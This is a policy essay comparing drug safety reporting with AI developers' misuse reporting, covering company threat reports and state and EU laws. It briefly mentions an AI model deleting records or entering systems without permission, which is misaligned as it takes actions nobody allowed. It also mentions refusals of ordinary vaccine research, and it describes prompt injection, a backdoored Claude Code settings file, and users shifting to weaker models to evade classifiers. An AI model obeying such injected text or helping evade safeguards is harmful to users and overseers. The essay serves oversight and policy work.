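# Periodic drug safety reports and risk management plans as templates for AI misuse reporting

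## How drugs are watched after approval, and why the method interests AI policy

A company that wins approval for a new medicine must keep collecting evidence about its safety, report that evidence to regulators at fixed intervals, keep a plan for each important risk and, for some drugs, restrict who may supply and receive them. This work is called pharmacovigilance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug safety monitoring across the European Union, defines it, following the World Health Organization, as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects "or any other medicine-related problem". The system is relevant to AI policy as a possible model for a recurring report in which an AI developer would account for the misuse of its products.

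Monitoring a drug after approval depends on the marketing authorisation, the licence without which nobody may sell it. Americans usually call this licence an approval, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. A regulator grants the licence after finding that the drug is safe and effective, and can later change its terms, suspend it or revoke it. FDA's *REMS* (2019), a guidance document on drugs that need special restrictions, defines a safe drug as one whose benefits, weighted by how likely and how important they are, outweigh its harms. New evidence about either the benefits or the harms can therefore change the judgement that led to approval.

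### What trials leave open

The evidence behind an authorisation comes mostly from clinical trials, which are poor at finding some kinds of harm. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) gives the standard explanation. (ICH is the international body in which drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical standards.) Trials include a limited number of patients, and investigators often leave out people at higher risk and people taking drugs for other illnesses. This allows a cleaner comparison but makes it harder to learn what will happen to an eighty-year-old on six medicines. Few participants take the drug for long, and staff watch all of them closely. After approval, the drug goes to people of all ages, with other diseases and other prescriptions, and nobody watches them as carefully.

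Trials enroll too few people to reliably detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes severe liver injury, the guideline's example of an event too rare for trials, in one patient in 10,000, or about a hundred in every million who take it. If 3,000 people take the drug in trials, the chance of seeing no case is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. When *n* patients take a drug and none has the injury, the highest true rate that still fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*, which here is one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the company would need about 30,000 patients, and one case would be weak evidence because liver injury has other causes too.

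The close monitoring is a subtler problem, because a trial's blood tests prevent harm as well as record it. Suppose a drug causes liver damage that reverses once the patient stops taking it. In a trial, a routine test shows rising liver enzymes, the doctor stops the drug and the patient recovers, so the trial ends with some abnormal laboratory values and no liver failures. That result is accurate for the drug used with monitoring, but in ordinary practice the drug may go to patients whom nobody tests. FDA gives this kind of drug as an example of one for which it may require laboratory monitoring.

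Regulators could require larger and longer trials, but patients who need the drug would then have to wait longer for it. EMA's *Legal framework*, an overview of EU drug safety law, describes the regulator's task as a balance between making a medicine available as early as possible and waiting until enough is known about it. Some side effects appear only after people have used a medicine for a long time, and no reasonable delay would reveal them. Regulators therefore approve drugs when some risks may still be unknown, and keep monitoring them afterward.

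### Urgent notice and periodic review

After a drug is approved, the company reports what it learns to the regulator by two routes. One is for urgent problems. EU guidance uses the term "emerging safety issue" for a problem that the company thinks needs the regulator's urgent attention because it could have a major impact on patients or on the drug's balance of risk and benefit. EMA's examples include an unexpectedly high death rate in an ongoing study and a decision by a regulator outside the EU to restrict or suspend the drug. The company must not hold such news for its next scheduled report.

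The other route is the periodic report, which a company files at regular intervals on a marketed drug. Under the ICH guideline, this report is not meant to give regulators first notice, and companies should send urgent information "through the appropriate mechanism", as EMA's text puts it. Nor is it meant for detecting new harms, which goes on continuously between reports as cases come in. If a regulator first learns of a serious new danger from a periodic report, the urgent route has failed.

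Periodic reports can reveal patterns that single notices cannot. One patient with liver failure is weak evidence about the cause. Suppose a company receives four such cases in a drug's first year and five in its second, from six countries, each too ambiguous to justify an alarm. Somebody has to review the nine cases together, compare them with the number of people who took the drug, and ask whether the result still fits what the company believed about the drug when it was approved. A fixed schedule makes the company do this whether or not anyone is worried. If a company sends no urgent notices for a year, that may be because nothing happened or because nobody looked. A periodic report is due in either case, and the company has to include its evidence for thinking that nothing has changed.

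### The periodic report, the risk management plan and the REMS

The periodic report is the oldest of the three instruments. In 1996 ICH completed guideline E2C, which was meant to give companies a common format for the periodic safety update report (PSUR). The report assessed new safety findings in light of how many patients had taken the drug, to determine whether the drug's safety information needed changing. ICH clarified the guideline in 2003 and rewrote it in 2012. Its members had come to think that a new risk means little unless it is weighed against the drug's benefits, and they wanted companies to stop repeating the same material in different documents. The result, in effect in the EU since January 2013, is the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER). The change is smaller in practice than the new name suggests, since a concise discussion of benefit is usually enough unless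 the drug's profile has changed. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that the EU adopted the new format but kept the old name to match its legislation, so the two abbreviations now refer to much the same document. ICH sets the format, but the duty to file comes from national or regional law. In the EU, the holder of the marketing authorisation must file even while the authorisation is suspended, because a suspension is temporary and the drug may return to the market.

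The EU risk management plan (RMP) is forward-looking, while the periodic report is mostly retrospective. In the plan, the company describes the drug's safety profile, the steps that will prevent or reduce its risks, the studies that will fill gaps in knowledge, and how it will measure whether the steps work. According to EMA's *Risk management plans*, the company must submit the plan with its application for a marketing authorisation, so it exists before the first sale, and must update it when new information may significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. Since 20 October 2023, the agency has published the plans themselves instead of summaries for all centrally authorised medicines.

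Risk management plans date from 2005, but their present legal basis is the EU pharmacovigilance law of December 2010, which EMA lists as Directive 2010/84/EU and Regulation (EU) No 1235/2010 and which took effect in July 2012. The law grew out of a review that the European Commission began in 2005 and an estimate that adverse reactions to medicines caused around 197,000 deaths a year in the EU. That estimate covers adverse reactions in general, including well-known reactions to old drugs, so it gives the size of the problem and not the number of lives that better monitoring would save. The recitals of *Directive 2010/84/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) state that authorities need data from after the authorisation to complement what they had at the time, and should have the power to impose duties on companies to that end. They also state that the key measures in a company's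 risk management system should become conditions of its marketing authorisation. This gives the plan its force, since a company that neglects a condition of its licence puts the licence at risk.

A general overhaul of EU medicines law will replace the existing framework. The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) puts the legislation's full application in late 2028, so the 2010 rules remain the ones to study for now.

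In the United States, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when a drug's label alone does not keep its benefits above its risks. Congress created the REMS in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which added section 505-1 to the main US statute on drugs. The provisions took effect on 25 March 2008. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Federal Register Notice* covers a group of older drugs that the law deemed to have a REMS from the start, and their makers had until 21 September 2008 to propose one. The FDA had already approved a small number of drugs with "risk minimization action plans", and many of the principles carried over to REMS.

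Unlike RMPs, which are routine, REMS are exceptions, because the FDA considers ordinary measures such as prescribing information sufficient for most drugs. It can impose a REMS before approval, or afterwards if new safety information makes one necessary. The strictest REMS can limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. The agency should also avoid unduly impeding patients' access, so it needs to justify each restriction. If the FDA believes a drug's risks would exceed its benefits even with a REMS, it will not approve the drug, or may seek to withdraw it if it is already on sale.

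Periodic safety reports and risk management plans have separate histories, but they are connected. ICH wrote the 2012 format for the periodic report so that parts of it could be identical to the matching parts of a risk management plan. EMA accepts a revised plan alongside a periodic report only when the revision results from that report. A finding from a scheduled review can therefore lead to a measure the company has to carry out, which makes the report more than a filing duty.

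### Misuse of a drug and misuse of an AI model

Drug regulators already define misuse, but their definition only partly matches the one AI policy needs. The EMA defines misuse of a medicinal product as intentional and inappropriate use that departs from the terms of the marketing authorisation. A plausible case is a student who takes a friend's stimulant to stay awake before an exam, where the person at risk is the student. A narrower category, misuse for illegal purposes, also requires the intention to cause an effect in another person. The examples are selling medicines for recreational use and using them to facilitate an assault.

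AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious software or running a fraud. It resembles the narrower category of drug misuse, but drug misuse is a departure from the terms of a marketing authorisation, and AI models have no such authorisation. A report on AI misuse would need another standard, such as the harm itself or the developer's rules for users.

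If someone asks a model to tidy a database and it deletes the records, or breaks into a system it had no permission to enter, the model has acted outside its instructions and nobody has misused it. The evidence in such a case concerns the model's behaviour, and the remedy is to train or contain the model. Evidence of misuse comes from what users ask for and do, and the remedies include blocking requests and closing accounts. Some cases are mixed, such as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that another person's AI assistant sends out private files. That still counts as misuse because a person set out to cause the harm, even though the assistant's owner did nothing wrong.

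In one respect, pharmacovigilance suits the problem of a runaway model better than the problem of misuse, because it was built to detect unintended harm. An adverse drug reaction is by definition unintended, so patients and doctors have no reason to conceal it, and a drug's effects do not change because a regulator is monitoring them. People who misuse AI models have strong reasons to hide what they are doing and can adapt to avoid detection. A misuse reporting system modelled on drug monitoring has to account for this from the beginning.

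The argument for borrowing the method anyway is that tests of an AI model before release, like drug trials, miss much of what happens in use. Testers are few, have little time, and do not include the people who will try hardest to misuse the model. After release, the developer holds most of the evidence in its account and conversation records, at least if it runs the model on its own servers and has not let others download it.

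The drug safety system combines several separate parts, including a reporting schedule, a way of counting, a table of suspected harms, a standing plan, restrictions on supply, and an authority that can change the licence. This makes it hard to judge whether the system as a whole is a good enough parallel for AI misuse reporting. For each part, the question is what a frontier developer (a company that trains and offers the most capable general-purpose AI models) would need in its place in a recurring misuse report, and where the comparison fails.

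## What AI developers report about misuse now, and what the law requires

Frontier developers voluntarily publish accounts of the misuse they find, usually called threat reports, which describe customers who used a model for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Several laws now also require developers to report on risk at set intervals to named recipients. Most of these legal duties concern catastrophes or risks that arise inside the company, so the required reports barely overlap with threat reports.

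### Anthropic's threat reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises "regular reports" on misuse in *Threat Intelligence*, a web page on how its investigators work, but gives no interval. Its reports came out in March, August and November 2025. The next one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The gaps between reports were five, three and ten months. The 2026 report is also slightly inconsistent about the period it covers. The introduction refers to the past eight months and the section on hacking to the past six, although the start date is the same.

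The September report covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and rival companies copying Claude's abilities. It includes nine influence operations and five cases in biology. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what a capable attacker does with Claude, but not how often anyone does it or whether it happened more in 2026 than in 2025.

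The figures for a single case can be very precise. One operator ran a set of fake dating apps on which Claude, posing as single people, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. One hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. But each case is measured in its own unit and over its own period, which makes cases hard to compare even within one chapter. In illicit distillation, a company covertly collects a stronger model's answers, often through fake accounts, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the Chinese developer Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to its competitor DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Moonshot's total is larger, but spread over the full three months it comes to about 250,000 exchanges a day, against roughly 860,000 for DeepSeek.

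Distillation also shows how a company's interests can influence the misuse categories it chooses, because the first victim is Anthropic itself. Anthropic's reason for including distillation is that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, which can then help people who want to do harm. That is a fair reason, but Anthropic would have a business motive to include distillation even if the reason were weaker.

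Anthropic lists the countermeasures it took in each case, which usually include closing accounts, adding detection and passing findings to authorities or other companies. The most useful passages describe what happened afterward. In May 2026 a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell access. Anthropic banned the accounts, and its partners took down the relay networks that had disguised the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new consumer subscriptions and had modified it to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

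A second biology case gives some evidence that Anthropic's classifiers worked. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. The models' help was mostly clerical by Anthropic's own estimate, which fits what those older models could do.

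The nearest thing to a proper count, with a stated category, period and method, is in another Anthropic publication, an analysis of attackers' methods. It draws on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which the company found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The count depends on enforcement as well as misuse, so a rise the following year could mean more attackers or better detection.

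### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives a running total of over 40 networks "disrupted and reported". This total excludes networks that OpenAI stopped but didn't write about, so it reflects what OpenAI publishes more than how much ChatGPT is misused.

OpenAI's misuse reports have become narrower. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten cases, and the contents page of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists eight entries. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One group wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that spread false claims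 of a leak of ChatGPT users' data. In August, OpenAI reported on a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet, where it banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) covers a single operation, and an October report covers two more, one Russian and one Iranian.

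OpenAI does not say in its June or 25 August report how many accounts it closed, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the October report also omits the number. Bans are the only countermeasure named in the June report, although the models also refused some requests, such as one for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

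OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. OpenAI put the June operations in Category One, the Russian campaign of August at the low end of Category Three, and October's fake Latin American think tank in Category Five, its first rating at that level. Anthropic gave Category Four to a Russian operator who wrote scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and Category Two to a French advertising firm that ran about 70 invented news sites.

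A common scale is an advantage, but this one measures how far an operation spread, and the model's part in it can be small. In the August campaign, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts that promoted the website of a supposed institute. Of the 36 articles on the site that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The rating also depends on evidence that the developer does not have. Anthropic explains that it can observe an operation while someone is building it on Claude, but once the material is released, it has to rely on public sources and other companies.

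OpenAI returns to an earlier case when the people behind it come back. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation it had first exposed a year before. The June 2026 report notes that an X account had reused images from an operation OpenAI exposed in October 2025, but says the overlap is too small to prove a connection. If an operation has not resurfaced, the reader cannot tell whether it stopped, moved to another company's model or learned to hide.

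### Google's threat tracker

Google comes closest to a regular schedule. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and updates the group's November 2025 findings. Later editions followed on May 11, September 8 and November 16, 2026, at intervals of 88, 120 and 69 days.

The trackers are less suitable as a record of how one company's product is misused. Google's analysts combine what they see on Gemini, Google's model, with other research and with investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps companies after break-ins. They also cover the misuse of tools that Google does not make. The November edition, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, describes suspected North Korean hackers who altered the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's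 programming assistant, so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. This breadth helps security teams, but a regulator who wanted to know how people misuse Gemini would have to separate the Gemini findings from the rest. Google lists its countermeasures for Gemini as a whole: classifiers, protections inside the model and the closing of malicious accounts.

All three series are meant mainly for people who defend against attacks, so some of these features make sense. Anthropic prints the domains and network addresses that attackers used so that others can block them, and a new attack method is worth publishing however rarely it is used. A complete and timely list of routine bans would help those readers much less.

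### Recurring duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set out in writing, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use* of their models.

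Internal use means use by the developer itself, for example when its engineers let a new model write code before the public has access. The duty responds to a reasonable concern that a powerful model may do harm inside the company while nobody outside knows it exists. That concern is mostly about a model acting outside its instructions. Because the duty does not cover use by customers, a developer could file four complete summaries a year without mentioning any customer misuse.

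SB 53 covers customer misuse through the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include some misuse. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

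Anthropic's cases show how much the legal requirements leave out. The chikungunya work at least involves a type of harm that the definition covers. A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. That case probably falls outside the definition, because people chose the targets and directed the work, and because the harm in lives and money was far below the threshold. The dating apps fall entirely outside it. Even for the chikungunya case, the transparency report requires a forward-looking assessment of the model, which a developer could write without describing the incident or saying that the operator came back.

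SB 53 also requires urgent notice of certain grave incidents, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. Because the summary will draw on these urgent notices, it will include little about ordinary misuse.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the California law and therefore covers misuse by customers about as little. Like that law, it requires a recurring summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Having nearly the same duty in a second state makes it harder for a developer to stop producing the summaries, and lets another set of officials read them.

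Illinois SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. An audit can provide an outside check on the company's account of itself, which none of the threat reports has. Its findings depend on which commitments the auditor tests. If a developer has promised only to control catastrophic risks, an auditor may confirm that it kept every promise without ever examining misuse such as romance scams.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

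The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those that could affect the whole EU market or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, which the European Commission can enforce.

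Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, its systemic risks, how the developer assessed them, the measures against them and the reasons for releasing it. The developer must update the report when there are grounds to think those reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months.

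This is the closest existing counterpart to a drug company's periodic report, and it covers more misuse than the American laws do. It must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Malicious users are central to at least the weapons and hacking risks, and can be behind manipulation as well. The Code also requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as channels for users' reports, watching public forums for patterns of use, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Small frauds, however numerous, are still not covered unless the developer judges that together they amount to a systemic risk.

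A developer may skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting on the world have not changed since the last report. Drug makers have to file periodic reports even though a medicine hardly ever changes after approval. The evidence about an AI model can also change while the model stays the same, because criminals can find a new use for it. The Code separately requires an update when the grounds for release weaken, but it leaves the developer to notice the new use and judge whether it is important enough.

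### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Internal controls and an auditor could produce good information about misuse, but the accord has no legal force, so no official can use it to make a company hand that information over.

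### The reports side by side

| Who reports, and in what | How often | What it covers | To whom | Compulsory? | Misuse by customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threat reports | No fixed interval; last gap ten months | Selected cases and the measures taken | Public; some findings to authorities and companies | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, threat reports | No fixed interval; several in 2026 | Selected operations | Public | No | Yes |
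| Google Threat Intelligence Group, AI Threat Tracker | Every two to four months in 2026 | Attackers' use of Gemini and other AI tools | Public | No | Yes, mixed with misuse of other companies' tools |
| Large developers, SB 53 summary | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| Frontier developers, SB 53 transparency report | At each new or substantially modified model | The model; from large developers, catastrophic-risk assessments | Public | Yes | Only if catastrophic |
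| Large developers, RAISE Act summary | As in California, from 2027 | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yes | No |
| Developers under Illinois SB 315, audit | Every year from 2028 | The developer's compliance | An auditor examines the developer | Yes | Only where the audited commitments include it |
| Signatories of the EU Code, Model Report | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Systemic risks and measures | EU AI Office | Signing is voluntary; the duties in the Act are not | Yes, at systemic scale |
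| Signatories of the White House accord | No reporting schedule | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | No required recipient for misuse findings | No | Not specifically |

### What a drug company's periodic report would add

A drug company has to account for all the relevant evidence it received during the reporting period, including routine cases and those that led nowhere. AI developers instead start their threat reports with the cases they found interesting. Anthropic evidently could do more, since it counted and classified a year's bans for hacking, but nothing requires it to do the same for the following year or for fraud.

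The drug report also reports harm alongside exposure, an estimate of how many patients took the medicine and for how long. None of the AI documents requires an equivalent figure. The case study gives no total for Claude's traffic, so readers can't tell what share the 2.36 million messages from the dating apps made up. The 832 accounts also lack a total for comparison.

When a drug company has opened an investigation into a suspected harm, its later reports must include that investigation until the company closes it and gives its reasons. AI developers have no such running list. Anthropic's account of the chikungunya platform shows what one could contain, including the measure taken, the date, the operator's return and the change in tactics. Anthropic could report the last two because the operator came back before publication. For most other cases in the same report, the account ends with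 the ban.

A confidential recipient would help with the most sensitive material. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and techniques in its biology cases, partly because the scientists may have meant no harm and naming them could put them in danger. A public report has to make such omissions. A drug regulator can see what the public cannot, and it receives reports from every company that sells a similar product. Having reports from several companies matters because attackers move between developers. Anthropic observed staff of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, give up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switch to an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This would look like an improvement in Anthropic's own figures, and only someone with both companies' reports could see that part of the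 misuse had moved to the other company.

Finally, drug companies weigh harm against benefit in the periodic report, so a drop in harm is not enough to make a good result. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5, its top generally available model, restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Fewer cases of biological misuse would count in favour of the filters, but a drug regulator would also ask how many vaccine researchers had asked an ordinary question and been refused.

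## The clock: reporting intervals, cut-off dates and the unit reported on

Anthropic publishes its threat reports at irregular intervals, and outsiders cannot know when the next one will appear. By contrast, regulators set the cut-off date and deadline for a drug company's next periodic report in advance, sometimes by more than a decade, and decide which products the report must cover.

### From first approval to deadline

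The reporting schedule starts on the day any country first approves a product containing the drug's active substance, the ingredient that produces its effect. In the ICH guideline that EMA published, this day is called the international birth date, and it is the same for every company that sells the substance. If a Japanese firm wins the first approval in March 2024 and a German firm launches its own version two years later, both count from March 2024. Regulators in different countries can then review the same information at the same time, and a company can write one report for all of them.

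Each reporting interval ends at a data lock point, the cut-off date for data in the report. The company then has 70 calendar days to file if the interval was six or twelve months long, and 90 if it was longer. A regulator can also request an ad hoc report outside the schedule, which is due within 90 days unless the request sets another deadline. Important information that arrives after the cut-off can still go into the report, in a section for late-breaking information.

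Each report has to stand alone, so the company presents new data from the interval alongside cumulative data from the start of the drug's history. Three new cases of liver failure in six months look ordinary if there were forty in the previous seven years, but alarming if there was only one. An assessor new to the drug can also start with the latest report without collecting the earlier ones.

Countries can keep different schedules under this arrangement. Suppose one regulator wants a report every six months and another wants one every year. Over two years the company prepares four reports. It sends all four to the first regulator and only the two year-end reports to the second. When regulators with different intervals share a cut-off date, they receive the same cumulative data, and the only difference is how much of it counts as new for each.

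### The EU schedule and the list that overrides it

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) sets out the usual EU schedule, which starts when the drug is authorised, even if it is not yet on sale. The company reports every six months until the drug goes on sale and for two years afterwards, then once a year for two years, then every three years. A drug that went on sale on 1 January 2020 would have six cut-off dates in its first four years on sale, falling every six months until January 2022 and then in January 2023 and January 2024. The next would be in January 2027.

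This schedule is now a fallback. For substances authorised in more than one member state, EU committees set the dates in the list of EU reference dates, which EMA first published in October 2012 and updates every month. For each substance, the list gives how often companies must report, the next data lock point and the filing deadline. The list is legally binding and, according to EMA, overrides both the usual schedule and any reporting frequency in a drug's licence. Changes take effect six months after publication.

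The main purpose of the list is to give all companies that sell the same substance the same cut-off date, so regulators can assess their reports together. Makers of generics, which are copies of an established drug, usually don't have to file unless the list requires it.

Aligned dates can also create a backlog. When the EU drew up the list in 2012, it gave 1,880 of 3,349 entries a 13-year interval, all with a cut-off in 2025. Most were old drugs with no pressing safety problem. By February 2022, 1,188 of these entries remained, against a normal load of about 868 substances a year. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical model built to spread them out. The proposed intervals were nine to ten years for 77% of the deferred substances.

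The age of the substance influenced the predicted interval most. Each safety signal in the past three years that had led to regulatory action shortened the interval by about five months. The model learned from intervals that national regulators had proposed for 45 substances, so it reflects regulators' judgment and is not evidence that a ten-year interval protects patients. It does show that regulators treat a substance's age as a reason to review it less often, and that the number of people available to read reports limits how often companies can usefully file them.

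### What changes the frequency

EU assessors who review a periodic report must also recommend when the next one is due. Section 2.8 of EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026, updated in April) gives the grounds for this recommendation. A new active substance normally starts with six-month intervals. A known substance in a new tablet or combination can usually follow the slower schedule that already applies to it. Low use is a reason for longer intervals, because a report on few patients would contain little anyone could act on.

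Heavy use shortens the reporting interval. EMA advises short intervals for a vaccine that health services will give to much of the population in a pandemic, and companies may have to submit brief safety summaries every month or two between the full reports.

Before keeping the reporting interval short because of an unresolved safety question, assessors have to ask whether frequent reports would bring in enough new information to lead to regulatory action or affect public health. They should generally lengthen the interval once they understand the problem. A continuing safety study is not enough reason to keep it short, since the company can submit the study separately.

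The 2013 guideline also lists two other reasons to change the reporting frequency: a significant change to the product, such as a new use or a new form that brings in more patients, and a signal of misuse or potential for misuse. Drug regulators therefore already accept that a product people may abuse can need closer attention than other products of the same age.

### The American schedule

The American rule is 21 CFR 314.80, which is available in the online code of federal regulations as eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. A company reports every quarter for three years from the drug's approval and once a year after that. Quarterly reports are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and annual reports within 60 days of the anniversary of approval. The FDA can extend the quarterly period or bring it back, for instance after it approves a major change to the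 drug. (REMS programmes have assessment dates of their own.)

Over the first three years, the American schedule produces twelve reports and the usual EU schedule produces five, but the reports differ in content. The American report contains a summary and analysis, plus a separate record of every adverse event that the company has not already sent in as an urgent 15-day alert. EU reports do not routinely list individual cases. The American periodic report also leaves out most events from foreign sales, while the international report covers events worldwide.

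FDA guidance describes how companies that sell in both markets can file the international report in place of the American one. FDA will also consider waiving the quarterly reports, but not the annual one.

### One report for each substance

A company normally writes a single report on an active substance, covering every approved use, dose and form, even if it sells the substance under different names. If a use or form needs separate treatment, the company gives it a section in the same report.

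According to EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019), the name of a substance covers all its salts and other chemical derivatives unless the list names one of them separately, so a company cannot avoid the schedule by selling a slightly different salt. Some substances have separate entries for creams and tablets, but EMA tells assessors to split an entry only in exceptional cases, when they expect significantly different safety profiles. A safety finding about one use of a substance will mostly be relevant to the others.

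### The same calendar for an AI model

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January and follows the drug timetable. The first data lock point is 1 July, and the report is due 70 days later, on 9 September. If the developer caught a fraud ring in the first week of January, the regulator would read about it in this report eight months later.

A drug regulator can still act on old evidence because the pill on sale in September is the same as the one on sale in January. AI models are replaced much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. A six-month reporting interval for Fable 5 would end on 9 December, and the report would be due on 17 February 2027, five and a half months after Fable 5.1 came out.

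The evidence would still be useful, since the people who misused Fable 5 would probably try its successor. A bigger problem is that if each report covered one model, the cumulative record would restart with every release. The regulator would see a series of short histories and could miss a slow rise in some kind of fraud across models.

The drug rules on withdrawn products would make this worse. If a company gives up a drug's licence before the filing deadline, EMA normally requires no further report, although in exceptional cases it can ask for a final one. This does little harm with medicines because they tend to stay on the market for years. Under the same rule, an AI developer that retired each model before its report was due could keep selling newer ones and never file a report.

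The start date also needs a substitute, because no authority approves an AI model. The day anyone outside the company first gets access would be a better choice than general release, because developers sometimes give selected customers access first, and reporting from general release would leave out any misuse by those customers. It would also be closer to the drug rule, under which reporting starts with the licence rather than the first sale.

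### Reporting by company or model family

Related models could be grouped for reporting, as drug regulators group the forms of an active substance. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would then share a reporting calendar and a cumulative record. Deciding which models are related is difficult, though. A laboratory can test whether two pills contain the same active substance, but developers choose their models' names, and an outsider can't tell from the version number how much of a model has changed. If developers reported by model family, they could start a new family whenever the current one's record looked bad.

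A rule like the one for salts would help. It would group any smaller, cheaper or specially trained version of a model with the original unless the regulator listed that version separately. But somebody would still have to judge, probably several times a year for each developer, whether a new model is different enough to count as an original.

Reporting by company avoids that judgement. It also suits the way misuse happens, because people move between a developer's models to get around its safeguards. The bird flu researcher and the Zhipu staff both used older or weaker Claude models to avoid the safeguards on stronger ones, so a report on the newest model alone would have left them out. A company-wide report would show which models such users moved to, at least while they stayed with the same developer.

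The main objection to reporting by company is that totals can hide a problem with one model. The drug system handles this well by keeping one report and requiring separate sections or tables where the figures differ. A company report could break down its cases by model and by how people reached the model, such as through a chat service, a programming tool or another firm's product. Models that anyone can download would need their own section, because the developer sees little of what people do with them.

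All the developers could also share one cut-off date. They do not sell the same product, but attackers move between them, and a regulator could follow those moves more easily if every company's figures covered the same months. This should not create a backlog like the one EU drug regulators had, because there are only a few frontier developers and each would file a single report.

### Shorter intervals

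Quarterly reports with the American 30-day deadline would provide evidence sooner. For the model released on 1 January, the first quarter would close on 31 March and the report would be due on 30 April, so the oldest case would be four months old instead of eight. But a quarterly report on Fable 5 would still have been due on 8 October, five weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. Shorter intervals are therefore a poor substitute for company-wide reporting, though they could be a useful addition to it.

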